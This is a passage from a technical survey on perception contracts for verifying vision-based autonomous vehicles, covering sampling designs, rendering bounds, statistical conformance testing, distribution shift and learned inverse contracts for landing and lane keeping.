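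The tests used synthetic pictures of a blurry white circle and 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The vehicle followed a periodic path under a simple model in which the controller sets the acceleration. A small neural network needed about 30,000 training images around this one path, while a method that matches each image to stored ones used about 200. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the slope condition kept the vehicle near the training data. Standard controllers let it leave that data, and then perception failed and the vehicle strayed further.

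The evidence for the slope itself is a set of plots of error against distance from the nearest training image. The test errors in these plots are well behaved, but a rare jump could be missing from them. The matching method has no guaranteed slope because it can fail abruptly when it finds no match, though Dean and colleagues saw no such failure with their controllers.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) applies a similar condition to an error bound that holds throughout a sampled region. The region must extend beyond the furthest waypoint by at least the lag behind a moving target plus the deviation that perception errors can cause.

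### Counting the images

Statistical claims for each cell need more images than a covering, because they need many images per cell where a covering needs one.

| Data set | Variables | Cells | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, finest grid | 2 | 160 | 48,000 |
| Six state variables, ten slices each | 6 | 1 million | 300 million |
| The same, with ten slices each for light and sun angle | 8 | 100 million | 30 billion |
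| AutoLand, one fit for all states | 7 | none | 40,000 |

The first three rows assume 300 images per cell. A simulator that produces ten images a second would take almost a year to generate the 300 million images.

An engineer can leave out variables that do not change the image. AutoLand can leave out speed, because a sharp image looks the same at any speed. Dividing each of the other five state variables into ten slices then takes 30 million images. Hsieh and colleagues did not divide the states by position along the road, because their simulated road is straight and looks the same everywhere. On a real road, however, position determines which cracks, shadows and junctions the camera sees.

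AutoLand's 40,000 samples cover five position and angle variables and two lighting variables. A regular grid with that many samples would have only about 4.5 points per axis. Random samples cover each variable much more finely, because all 40,000 have different distances to the runway, for example, but they leave gaps in the combinations of variables. If the samples were drawn uniformly at random, a block spanning a quarter of each variable's range would contain only 2.4 samples on average and would have a 9 per cent chance of containing none.

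This density may still be enough for AutoLand, if perception errors change slowly over the ranges that Li and colleagues sampled.

### Ways to choose the states

| Design | States it misses | What the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a box | Anything outside the box; image histories | A share of the box |
| Along the reference path | States off the path, including those after an error | A share of the path |
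| From closed-loop runs | States that this controller rarely reaches | A share of similar runs |
| Dense where tolerance is small | Failures where tolerance is large | A share of the box, after reweighting |
| Directed by a failure search | Failures unlike those found | Examples, but no share |

Uniform sampling spreads samples evenly over the box, whether or not the vehicle visits those states. With seven variables, only one sample in 128 lies in the middle half of every range. A well-controlled aircraft spends most of its time in these middle states, but they get only about 310 of 40,000 samples. Uniform samples do cover the corners, which is how the lane-keeping maps revealed LaneNet's failures there.

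Li and colleagues took samples along the racing drone's reference path because its particle filter's estimates may improve during a flight and get worse in rapid turns. The contract therefore applies only to that course, and a new arrangement of gates needs new data. The samples also did not match the flights. The contract contained 72.4 per cent of the samples but 93.6 per cent of the estimates in 20 simulated flights. One possible reason is that the filter became more accurate during each flight.

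Samples from closed-loop runs contain states in the right proportions, but successive images are nearly identical. The 30 simulated landings of AutoLand produced 30,000 pairs of true and perceived values, but covered only 30 starting states and 30 combinations of ambient light and sun angle.

Such runs also provide little data on the states that follow an unusual error. Suppose the errors of the one-number car are independent and spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 metres. The proof has to cover offsets up to 0.4 metres, but the car is more than 0.3 metres from the centre in fewer than one step in a hundred. If it is at 0.4 metres and the camera errs by 0.8 metres in the direction that pushes the car outward, the next offset is 0.6 metres, where the runs have supplied no images. A network with the same gap in its training data may also err more at 0.6 metres, which is how the standard controllers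 of Dean and colleagues went wrong.

A simulator can supply the missing data. The engineer steers the simulated car with the worst value the contract allows, renders an image at every state it reaches, and runs the perception module on each image without passing the result to the controller. This takes the car out to 0.4 metres. The data must extend to 0.6 metres to also cover a single error of 0.8. Dean and colleagues widened their data more mildly, by adding random pushes to the path in the training runs.

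The tolerable sets show where images are most useful. In the one-number car, an error becomes dangerous at 2 metres at the centre and 1 metre at the edge. If the observed errors are 0.2 metres and the slope is at most 20, one-step safety needs an image about every 18 centimetres at the centre and every 8 centimetres at the edge. That makes about 17 images for the lane, compared with 25 if the closer spacing were used throughout. But for the lane-keeping car under the strict requirement, sampling only where the tolerance is small would have missed LaneNet's failures in the corners, because the images would have been at the centre of the lane.

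*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a related idea to divide the state space for a proof. When a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, it estimates the boundary between them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between tested points, and splits the cell there. When the bounds for a cell are too loose, it splits the cell along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. Splitting along a single variable only doubles the number of cells. The method replaces the camera with a deterministic model, so labelled images are still needed to show that the model resembles the camera.

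A failure search such as the one by Ghosh and colleagues finds harmful images with few simulations. Because it selects images for being harmful, their share of the data doesn't measure how often the module fails, and a quantile fitted to them describes only failing drives. An engineer can still add them to the fitting data to widen the contract where it is too narrow, as long as the conformance figure comes from a separate random sample.

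### Conditions that somebody has to list

The environment, like the state, adds dimensions that the data must cover, but nobody has a complete list of them, and the study's designers choose which to include. Hsieh and colleagues chose road type and time of day, and note that in a real system some of the relevant parameters may be unknown or change over time.

The lane-keeping study's 300 images per cell cover three road types and two kinds of light. If the images are split evenly, each combination has 50 images in a cell, and the statistical margin for one combination is 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for all 300 images. Covering each combination separately requires many more images as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as rain or a dirty lens, have 1,024 combinations. With 300 images for each combination in all 160 cells, the study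 would need about 49 million images.

A simulator holds an unlisted variable at one value, and the conformance figure doesn't show that the data contain no others. In recorded data, the variable takes whatever values occurred during recording, and these may be correlated with a listed variable. If it rained during the evening drives and no others, the effect of rain looks like an effect of dusk. DaRePC would then remove dusk from the operating conditions and keep rainy afternoons.

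Recording images repeatedly at the same state and under the same listed conditions can reveal a variable missing from the list. AutoLand's perception always returns the same output for the same image, so two such recordings should give nearly the same estimate. If they do not, something else is changing the images. This test works only with a real camera, because a simulator has no unlisted variation and the two estimates agree exactly.

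Rare conditions are easy to sample in simulation, where the engineer sets the fog level. On the road, if glare affects one image in 1,000, the engineer has to record about 300,000 images to get 300 with glare. Most projects would search their recordings for the rare condition or record when it is likely, for example when the sun is low. Either choice makes glare more common in the data than in service, so the engineer has to report conformance under glare separately or weight it by the true frequency of glare.

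### Sets of images from a three-dimensional scene

The pixel bounds from *Abstract Rendering* remove the need to assume how the image changes between samples. To draw a scene made of coloured blobs, a renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, computes how strongly it covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. *Abstract Rendering* carries linear upper and lower bounds through these four steps.

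To blend the blobs, the method checks whether one blob in each pair is in front of the other, which avoids sorting them all by distance. In an example with three blobs, sorting gave an upper limit of 0.653 for the red value of a pixel, the pairwise version gave 0.575, and random sampling found values up to 0.574. The step that measures how strongly a blob covers a pixel inverts a matrix, and for long, thin blobs the inverse is extremely sensitive to small changes in the matrix. For one such blob, a range of about 1 per cent in a matrix entry became a range from 38 to 52 in the inverse. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs tightened the limits considerably, so the scene has to be trained for the proof as well as for appearance.

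The theorem states that the limits contain the colour of every pixel for every scene and camera in the given sets. In the table, the gap of a pixel is the distance between its lowest and highest possible colours. It is 0 if the colour is known exactly and 1.73 if the pixel could be anything from black to white. Camera movements are in each scene's units, presumably metres.

| Scene | Camera movement covered | Image | Time | Average gap, proved | Average gap, sampled |
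|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 2 along one axis | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 along every axis | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Tree stump | 0.002 along every axis | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 0.5 along every axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | 0.001 radians, one angle | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The true gap lies between the sampled gap and the proved one, because random sampling can miss the extremes. In the airport scene, which has almost 880,000 blobs, the proved gap is nine times the sampled one for the shift and twenty times for the rotation. Dividing the set of cameras into smaller parts tightens the limits but takes longer. For the pine trees with a movement of 10, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but increased the time from 48 minutes to 82.

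A corridor covering a whole approach, 2,300 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, contains 92,000 boxes with sides of 1 metre. At 20 minutes per box, the airport scene would take three and a half years of computing for one aircraft attitude and one kind of light. The work splits easily among many processors, but each added angle or lighting variable multiplies the number of boxes, as it does the number of cells in a grid.

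Habeeb and colleagues' interval images, computed for scenes made of triangles, have tighter average bounds than *Abstract Rendering* for larger camera movements. *Abstract Rendering* was 2 to 14 times faster in most comparisons on 49 by 49 pixel images, and it handles rotation, which the older method does not.

The proof can also cover environment variables, because scene parameters can vary too. In three tests on the pine trees, the method allowed the red value of the trees to vary by 0.5, the trees to move by 1 metre, or their opacity to change by 0.1. The resulting limits contained all the sampled images. Someone still has to specify which blobs may change and how, and such a scene has no parameter for glare inside the lens.

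The second version of *Abstract Rendering*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, passes the pixel limits through a neural network that reads the image. The aim is to find the camera positions and scene changes for which a trained network reliably gives the right label or pose. This analysis is open-loop, meaning that it leaves out the controller and the vehicle's motion. The first paper left closed-loop verification to future work.

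A perception contract needs only the open-loop answer. If the limits on the network's estimate lie inside M(x) for every state x in a box, the module conforms throughout that box. Showing this would require no sampling distribution or assumed slope, but an engineer would still need real images to measure how far a real camera departs from the modelled scene. The pixel limits must also be tight enough to keep the limits on the estimate inside M(x), and for the airport scene they are still far from tight.

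## Measuring conformance on held-out, shifted and real data

Limits proved at the pixel level are still too loose for a scene as large as an airport, so engineers measure conformance on labelled images. Suppose a contract contains 950 of 1,000 estimates. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so with 95 per cent confidence the contract contains at least 91.1 per cent of the estimates the same sampling procedure would produce in the long run.

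This claim is justified only if the 1,000 images were drawn independently of one another and the contract does not depend on them. It also applies only to settings where states and conditions occur as often as they did in the sample.

Hoeffding's margin is often wider than necessary because it is the same for a share of 50 per cent as for one of 99 per cent, although the higher share varies much less from sample to sample. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval accounts for this and gives 93.7 per cent in the example. The difference matters most when an engineer makes claims about many cells at once. With 300 images per cell and Hoeffding's margin, no result could support a conformance of 90 per cent in all 160 cells of the lane-keeping grid. With the exact interval, a contract that contains 96 per cent of the images in every cell is enough.

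### Testing on the samples that shaped the contract

LearnContract fits a contract to a set of images, then reports the share of those same images that satisfy it. How much this biases the reported share depends on how flexible the fit is.

Suppose an engineer divides the states into 4,000 cells with ten images in each, and uses the largest error in each cell as its radius. A new error in a cell is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when ranked with the ten old ones, so it exceeds them all in one case out of eleven, and the true conformance is about 91 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 per cent would give a lower bound of 99.1 per cent, because the contract contains all 40,000 images. That bound is invalid because the same images were used to choose the radii.

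A similar argument covers other fits. Suppose one of n + 1 samples is left out and the smallest contract containing the rest is fitted. The left-out sample can fall outside this contract only if the contract fitted to all n + 1 samples would shrink without it. If the radius is a linear formula with k coefficients, there are generally at most k such samples, so the chance that the left-out sample falls outside is at most k/(n + 1). With 40,000 images, this limit is 10 per cent for the 4,000 separate radii and 0.025 per cent for a formula with ten coefficients.

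Reusing the training data for evaluation therefore does little harm when LearnContract fits a simple formula to tens of thousands of samples. It does much more harm with a flexible learner such as Perceptor, whose trees classified the training pairs almost perfectly but in one experiment got only 53.6 per cent of the new pairs right in the harder regions.

An engineer can avoid the problem by fitting the contract to half the images and testing it on the other half. With 40,000 images and δ = 0.1 per cent, this widens the margin from 0.9 to 1.3 points, but the guarantee then holds for any fitting method, however complicated.

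### Refitting until the proof succeeds

A loop that discards contracts until one passes will tend to keep one that passed by luck. Suppose an engineer fits 20 contracts, each with a true conformance of 89.5 per cent, tests each on 1,000 new images, and accepts any that reaches 91 per cent. Each contract has about a 7 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 75 per cent.

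Splitting the allowed failure probability across DaRePC's 13 landing contracts would require more than 600,000 samples in total. A method that needs fewer samples is to run the loop on whatever data gives a reasonable fit, freeze the final contract, and test it once on 34,500 new samples. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

If the frozen contract fails this test and the engineer refits it, the test set has influenced the next contract, so another test needs new data. The engineer doesn't know in advance how many tests will be necessary, but can give the k-th test 1/(k(k + 1)) of the allowed failure probability, because these shares (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on) add up to one. With the landing system's ε and δ, the first test needs 38,000 samples and the thirteenth needs 60,600.

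Using the samples to choose the operating conditions causes the same kind of error. Suppose the contract misses 15 per cent of the estimates in every light condition, and an engineer divides the conditions into small patches with ten samples each. Removing every patch with three or more misses discards 18 per cent of the patches and raises the measured conformance from 85 to 89 per cent. The true conformance in the remaining patches is still 85 per cent, because the removed patches had more misses only by chance.

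Li and colleagues used a fixed data set this way when they tested whether successive contracts are nested. In the main algorithm, LearnContract draws new samples after every removal, which avoids this error.

### Fourteen misses per landing

After the loop finished, Li and colleagues also tested the landing contract on fresh data from 30 simulated landings of 1,000 steps each. The contract contained 29,590 of the 30,000 estimates and missed 410, or almost 14 per landing. The safety proof assumes no misses. If misses were independent, the probability of a landing without one would be 0.9863 to the power of 1,000, or about one in a million.

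Yet in 30 landings, possibly the same ones, all met the safety requirement and 29 stayed inside the computed reachable sets.

One possible explanation is that the misses come in streaks. All 410 could belong to a few landings in bad light. Li and colleagues pooled the estimates from all landings, so their figure does not show how many landings had no misses.

Another explanation is slack in the proof, which assumes the worst allowed error at every step, while real errors partly cancel. For example, suppose the one-number car's errors are spread evenly up to 0.4 metres, except that on 1.4 per cent of steps the error is 0.5 metres in a random direction. The car leaves the proven interval from −0.4 to 0.4 only if one of these larger errors pushes it outwards when it is already more than 0.3 metres from the centre. It is that far from the centre on about 1.2 per cent of steps, so the chance of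 leaving is about 0.008 per cent per step and below 9 per cent over 1,000 steps. At least 91 of 100 drives therefore stay inside the interval, although each has about 14 misses.

When misses come in streaks, fewer runs contain a miss, but each miss is more dangerous. If the error is 0.5 metres outwards at every step, the car moves from the centre to 0.25, 0.375 and then 0.44 metres, so three misses in a row take it out of the interval. Glare on a runway could cause a streak like this because it lasts for many images.

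This slack is no guarantee, because the contract doesn't limit how large a miss can be or how long a streak of misses can last. The sample of 30 landings is also small enough that, at 95 per cent confidence, up to 15 per cent of landings could leave the reachable sets.

### Counting runs instead of images

Consecutive images from one landing are nearly identical, so 30,000 estimates from 30 landings are not independent. Treating them as independent gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.7 points at 95 per cent confidence. Using one conformance share per landing gives 30 independent values and a margin of 22 points, so the 98.6 per cent conformance supports only a claim of at least 76 per cent for new landings.

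A guarantee for a whole run requires the contract to hold at every step, not just on average. One way to get this guarantee is to bound the error separately at each step and add up the failure probabilities. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that these bounds become too conservative as the run gets longer. For a run of 1,000 steps and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, each step is allowed a failure probability of only 0.005 per cent, and conformal prediction needs at least 19,999 recorded runs to give a finite bound. If the engineer uses only the worst error from each run, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound.

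Geng and colleagues prove that if the errors of a new run stay within their bounds at every step with 95 per cent probability, the run stays inside the reachable sets with at least that probability. Average conformance per image does not give this safety guarantee.

The 30 landings could have served this purpose. For each landing, an engineer would divide every estimate's distance from the fitted centre by the contract's radius there and keep the largest ratio. The engineer would then enlarge the contract by multiplying its radius by the largest of the 30 ratios. A new landing of the same kind would have at most a 1 in 31 chance of breaking the enlarged contract. If the reachable sets still fit inside the shrinking boxes, a new landing would have at least a 96.7 per cent chance of being safe, on average over such sets of 30.

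An engineer who simulates whole landings can estimate safety without a contract by counting the safe ones. If all 299 simulated landings are safe, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of landings are safe. The contract is more useful when flying is expensive, because a perception team can check single images against it. It also helps to explain a failure, since the engineer can see at which state the estimate left the set the contract allows.

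### When conditions differ from the sample

A conformance figure depends on the mixture of states and conditions in the sample. Conformance to the landing contract happened to be higher in flight, where the mixture was different, than in the fitting samples. Hsieh and colleagues warn that a conformance figure cannot support a safety claim without knowledge of how the sample relates to real conditions.

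Partial knowledge of how often each state and condition occurs in service can still bound the share of misses. If no combination of state and condition is more than five times as common in service as in the sample, the share of misses is at most five times as large, so a contract that misses 2 per cent of the sampled estimates misses at most 10 per cent in service.

An engineer who knows how common each condition is in service can reweight the sample, weighting each image by the frequency of its condition in service divided by its frequency in the sample. Suppose a contract contains 95 per cent of the estimates in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog. A sample with equal numbers of clear and foggy images gives 77.5 per cent. Reweighting gives 91.5 per cent for a region with fog on one day in ten, and 67 per cent for a harbour with fog on eight days in ten.

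Reweighting makes the sample less informative, because a few heavily weighted images can dominate the result. The effective sample size, which replaces n in Hoeffding's formula, is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

| 1,000 sampled images | Conditions in service | Effective sample size | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in fog | Half in fog | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
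| Half in fog | One tenth in fog | 610 | 5.0 points |
| One hundredth in fog | Half in fog | 40 | 19 points |

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the sample. It also assumes that the module behaves the same way in each listed condition wherever the vehicle goes. A scratched lens breaks this assumption, because the module then gives a different estimate for the same state in the same weather.

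For a change like that, the engineer needs new labelled images. But a frozen contract is easy to test in a new place because it cannot have adapted to the new data. If it contains all of 300 independent new estimates, its conformance there is at least 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If it misses too many, the safety proof is no longer supported there, and the test does not measure how safe the system still is.

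### Combining a safety proof with a test in the new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, which Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin presented at the ATVA conference in October 2025, addresses this gap. A perception contract specifies which errors may occur, but their model also describes how often they occur. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the states into tiles and the estimation errors into bins. Collect labelled estimates for every tile in the original environment, and count how often each error bin occurs.
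2. Turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability of that bin.
3. For every tile and error bin, use the controller and the dynamics to find the tiles the system can reach next.
4. Run a model checker, a program that assumes the worst probabilities inside the intervals and the worst reachable tiles. It returns a lower limit on the chance that a run meets the requirement.
5. Collect labelled runs in the new environment, and compute how likely it is that the error frequencies there lie inside the old intervals.

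The fifth step uses Bayesian inference to compute a confidence for each tile. It starts from a uniform belief over all possible error frequencies in the tile and updates that belief with the new counts. A program then draws many sets of frequencies from the updated belief, and the share of sets inside the intervals is the tile's confidence. Peper and colleagues take the median over all tiles as the confidence for the whole system. They conclude, with this confidence, that the system in the new environment meets its requirement with at least the probability from the fourth step.

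The method was tested on Mountain Car with a vision network and noisy images. The grid had 1,008 tiles with 100 estimates in each, and the resulting model had about 23,000 transitions and took about 300 seconds to build. The car had to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. The proven probability of doing so was 0.9991 both from position 0.2 with speed 0.07 and from position 0.3 with speed 0.06.

These two starts hardly test the camera. Under the benchmark's standard equations, the car reaches the goal from either of them within four steps even if it pushes backwards all the way, so the proof would succeed with random estimates.

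The mountain car validation used 50 new runs with the same image noise as the original data, so it did not test a changed environment. A separate test used a simpler simulated system without images, in which an agent moves to a waypoint that it locates with random error. Four data sets from the original environment gave confidences between 0.65 and 0.78. The method detected the shift in all ten environments with a strong constant bias, giving a confidence of 0 in each, and the agent's success rate in them fell from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50 per cent. Peper and colleagues left out the weaker biases because they could not say for certain whether those environments still fitted the model, so the method's sensitivity to small shifts is unknown.

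The median is a weak basis for a guarantee, because almost half of the tiles can have a confidence of zero without affecting it. A lane camera that fails only in the outer third of the lane would pass. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few new samples get very low confidence even when nothing has changed. They describe the minimum over all tiles as the conservative choice.

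Even the minimum overstates the confidence that the frequencies fit in every tile at once. The method updates each tile separately, so the joint confidence is the product of the tiles' confidences. If each of the waypoint system's 576 tiles had a confidence of 99 per cent, the product would be 0.3 per cent. The intervals from the second step have a similar problem. The printed algorithm divides the allowed failure probability among the error bins of a tile but not among the tiles, so at 5 per cent, up to 50 of the mountain car's 1,008 tiles could have a wrong interval on average.

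The model also samples the environment independently at every step, so a miss at one step does not make a miss at the next more likely. Glare that lasts for a whole approach violates this assumption. A perception contract does not rely on it, because it allows any sequence of errors inside its sets.

Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation of their approach, and add that testing each tile separately takes many samples. They suggest using statistical models that cover the whole state space and concentrating validation on the states that matter most for the proof.

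### Labels and images from the real world

A simulator gives the true state exactly, but on a road or runway another sensor has to measure it, and that sensor has errors of its own. Hsieh and colleagues suggest GPS for the car, and Li and colleagues mention GPS and Vicon, a camera system that tracks objects in a laboratory.

If the reference is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, an engineer can safely test the 40-centimetre band by counting an estimate as conforming only if it lies within 30 centimetres of the label. Fitting a contract directly to imperfect labels usually makes it too wide. When the camera and the reference have independent errors of typical size 10 centimetres, their difference has a typical size of 14 centimetres, so the contract is about two fifths wider than one fitted to the camera's error alone.

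Errors that the camera and the reference share are more dangerous. If engineers use the same lane map to calibrate the camera and label the images, and the map is 20 centimetres off, the labels will agree with the estimates and the test won't reveal the error. Labels can also be late. If an aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second, a label that is a tenth of a second late is wrong by a metre along the approach. Grossly wrong labels are easier to handle when they are rare. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the measured share of conforming estimates is off by at most one percentage point.

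There is little field evidence for perception contracts. The conformance figures for lane keeping, crop rows, landing and drone racing all come from rendered images, although the later landing study also used Google Earth views of real airports. Li and colleagues planned hardware tests of DaRePC as future work. Peper and colleagues plan to apply their method to physical drones and fixed-wing aircraft, and call it an open question whether scenes reconstructed from photographs are a sound substitute for real ones.

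*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a field study of a boat that collects floating waste, has a design that would suit perception contracts. It first replaces the camera with simulated perception, both in the Gazebo simulator and on the real boat, and gives both the same goals. Any difference between the simulated and real runs then comes mainly from the boat's motion, actuators and timing. After that, the researchers run field trials with the real camera, because a simulator cannot reproduce changing outdoor light.

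A team with a perception contract could divide its field tests in the same way. In the first tests, GPS would supply the true state x, and the controller would receive values picked from M(x), including the most harmful ones. This would test whether the dynamics and the controller behave as the correctness proof assumes. The team would then switch to the camera and count the drives that stay inside the contract from start to finish. If 59 independent drives all do, the team can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such drives stay inside it.

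## Learning the reverse map from a perceived value to the possible true states

Software on board a vehicle cannot look up M(x), because it does not know the true state x. In service it has only the perceived value y. It can still work backwards from y to the true states that could have produced it. These states form the preimage of y:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x).

If the perception module conforms to M, the preimage of a perceived value always contains the true state. When the module returns y in state x, y is in M(x) because the module conforms to M, so x is in M⁻¹(y) by definition.

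The preimage of a perceived value contains the true state exactly when the perceived value lies within the contract. If a contract contains 92 per cent of the sampled perceived values, its preimages therefore contain the true state for those same samples.

### What one camera reading implies

For the one-number car with the 40-centimetre band, a camera reading of 0.5 means the car is between 0.1 and 0.9 metres left of the centre line. The band allows no reading above 1.4 while the car is in the lane, so such a reading shows, without a reference sensor, that the camera's error has exceeded the band or the car has left the lane.

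If the error bound depends on the state, as Turnquist's bounds for separate regions do, the preimage must include the possible states from every region. Suppose the camera errs by at most 0.2 metres when the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre, and by at most 0.6 metres further out. If the camera reads 0.4, the preimage runs from 0.2 to the lane edge. Using only the bound for the region where the camera places the car would give offsets from 0.2 to 0.6. That would miss possible states such as 0.9, where the error of 0.5 is within the outer bound.

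*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses one radius for all states, so the reverse map can use the same radius. If the perceived value is within that radius of the true state, then the true state is within that radius of the perceived value.

Whether a preimage contains the true state depends only on whether the module conforms to the contract, so a contract designed for correctness can give a dangerous preimage. In the one-number car, the tolerable estimates at offset d run from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. If an engineer uses this set as the contract, the preimage of a reading of −1 contains no offset above 0.5. But in the earlier example, a shadow made the camera return −1 when the car was at 0.8. The preimage leaves out exactly the states in which the reading does harm. An engineer who wants preimages should therefore fit the sets to the module's errors, whether or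 not the safety proof then succeeds.

### Learning the set directly

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to map a perceived value to a set that should contain the true value, without using a forward contract. They called this map an inverse perception contract.

A quadcopter had to land on a pad at an unknown position. Standard software estimated the pad's position from camera images of a printed marker on the pad, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own state. Most of the error in the position estimate arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, so the error probably grew with the quadcopter's speed. The network takes the estimate and the quadcopter's state and returns an ellipsoid for the pad's position, with three numbers for the centre and nine for the size and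 shape.

The training objective balances misses against size. Let g be the distance of the true position from the ellipsoid's centre, scaled so that g = 1 on the surface. Apart from a constant, each sample contributes

max(0, (g − 1)/α + 1) + 2λ × log(volume).

The first term is a hinge loss, used in place of a count of misses because a count gives training no gradient to follow. In one dimension, take an interval with a radius of 0.4 and α = 0.2. The loss is 0 for a true value 0.3 from the centre, 0.5 for one at 0.36, 1 for one on the boundary and 2.25 for one at 0.5. The penalty starts inside the interval, which leaves a margin. Without the second term, the network could avoid all misses by returning enormous sets. LearnContract's user sets a target share, but here the share of misses depends indirectly on α and λ.

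Sun and colleagues also prove a bound. For N independent samples and any ε, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²),

miss rate ≤ average hinge loss on the sample (capped at 1) + (12/α) × L × √(P/N) + ε.

P is the number of parameters in the network, and L limits how fast g changes with those parameters. With 12 state variables and three coordinates as inputs, the network has about 10,900 parameters. With the 5,000 samples used, the middle term is about 17.7 × L/α. A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless L/α is below about 0.06. If L/α were 1, reducing the middle term to 0.01 would take about 16 billion samples.

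The test on new flights is better evidence. The learned sets missed the true position in 0.19 per cent of measurements. This figure must come from a larger sample than the roughly 300 measurements per test that the paper mentions, since one miss in 300 is already 0.33 per cent. The miss rate rose to 11.05 per cent when the researchers enlarged the camera's buffer from one image to five, which made the images lag further behind. They take this as a sign that the sets are not needlessly large.

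### Landing with and without the learned sets

The motors may stop only inside a box above the pad that is 10 centimetres long, 10 wide and 5 high. The landing procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the pad's position and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box of that size, fly to the middle of its top and stop the motors.
3. Otherwise, fly towards the ellipsoid's centre but stop at its surface, since the pad could be anywhere inside.
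4. Measure again.

If the true position is in the ellipsoid, the second step is certain to stop the motors in the permitted box. With the learned sets, the quadcopter landed correctly at all ten randomly chosen pad positions. A baseline that used the same procedure with a tiny ellipsoid around every estimate failed nine times.

The baseline always trusts its first measurement, so the experiment shows the value of rejecting a poor one, but not that the learned sets are better than a simple rule such as always measuring again from close up. Sun and colleagues also note that a new measurement is not necessarily more accurate, so the procedure is not guaranteed to end.

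The miss rate over all measurements need not hold for the landings either, because the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small. Suppose 2 of 1,000 ellipsoids miss the pad, and only 20 are small enough for a landing. If both misses are among those 20, one landing in ten fails, although the overall miss rate is 0.2 per cent. An engineer should measure the miss rate on the small ellipsoids alone.

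### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues used the reverse map to correct a car's perception while the car follows another along a lane. They considered the exact preimage too complex to compute, so they trained a Bayesian neural network to predict the true state and the weather conditions from the perceived value. The network's weights are probability distributions, and each query draws new values from them, so repeated queries return different states, which they used in place of the preimage. They collected about 5,000 pairs from three hours of driving under a safe controller, in 20 kinds of weather and on three road shapes, and kept a fifth for validation.

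The correction then picks the riskiest sampled state in the invariant R and gives the controller the value that a perfect sensor would return in that state. A state's risk grows as the car gets closer to the lane edge, the car ahead or a dangerous heading.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car never leaves R under three premises. The preimage must contain the true state, the controller must be safe with perfect perception, and any command that keeps a riskier state in R must also keep every less risky state there. (A finite list of sampled states almost never contains the exact true state, so the proof needs the whole region that the samples span.)

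The third premise suits the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for the nearest possible position is also enough for any position further away. But in a lane, there is danger on both sides. Suppose the one-number car is at 0.3 and its camera reads −0.1, an error that the 40-centimetre band allows. The preimage runs from −0.5 to 0.3, and the state nearest to a lane edge is −0.5. The controller steers left as if the car were there, which moves the car to 0.55. Without the correction, the car would have moved only to 0.35.

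### Thirty-three recoveries and twelve failures

The tests in the CARLA driving simulator combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. One network, YOLO, detected the car ahead, and another, LaneNet, detected the lane markings. When the controllers used true values from the simulator, all 54 drives were safe. When they used the networks' estimates, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 scenarios, and the correction recovered 33 of them. The other nine drives, all in clear weather, were safe with and without the correction.

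Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to non-conformance. In the logs of these drives, the true state was sometimes outside the learned set, so the theorem did not apply. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many of the 33 recovered drives probably contained misses too. On scenarios outside the training data, the sets contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of samples. If misses were independent, a drive with 25 readings would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one. The results also depend strongly on the controller.

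| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit, which aims at a point ahead on the path | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same networks and reverse map, so either some controllers steer the car into states where the sets miss the true state more often, or some handle a miss better. Counting misses in the recovered drives as well would help distinguish these explanations.

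The drives took 2.8 per cent longer on average than drives with perfect perception, and about 2.6 per cent longer in clear weather, where the car needed no correction. The reverse map receives only the perceived value, not the image, so it returns the same set for the same reading in fog and in sunshine. Sets wide enough to protect the car in fog therefore also slow it down in good weather.

### How the mix of states changes the answer

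A reverse map describes which states a given reading comes from. It changes with the mix of states in the data, unlike a forward contract, which describes the readings a given state produces regardless of how often the vehicle is in that state.

Suppose a car is either at the centre of its lane or 0.9 metres to the left. At the centre, the camera reads 0 in 90 per cent of images. At 0.9 metres, it misses a marking and reads 0 in 30 per cent of images.

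| Training images taken at 0.9 | Share of zero readings that come from 0.9 | Smallest set with 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | the centre only |
| 50% | 25% | both positions |
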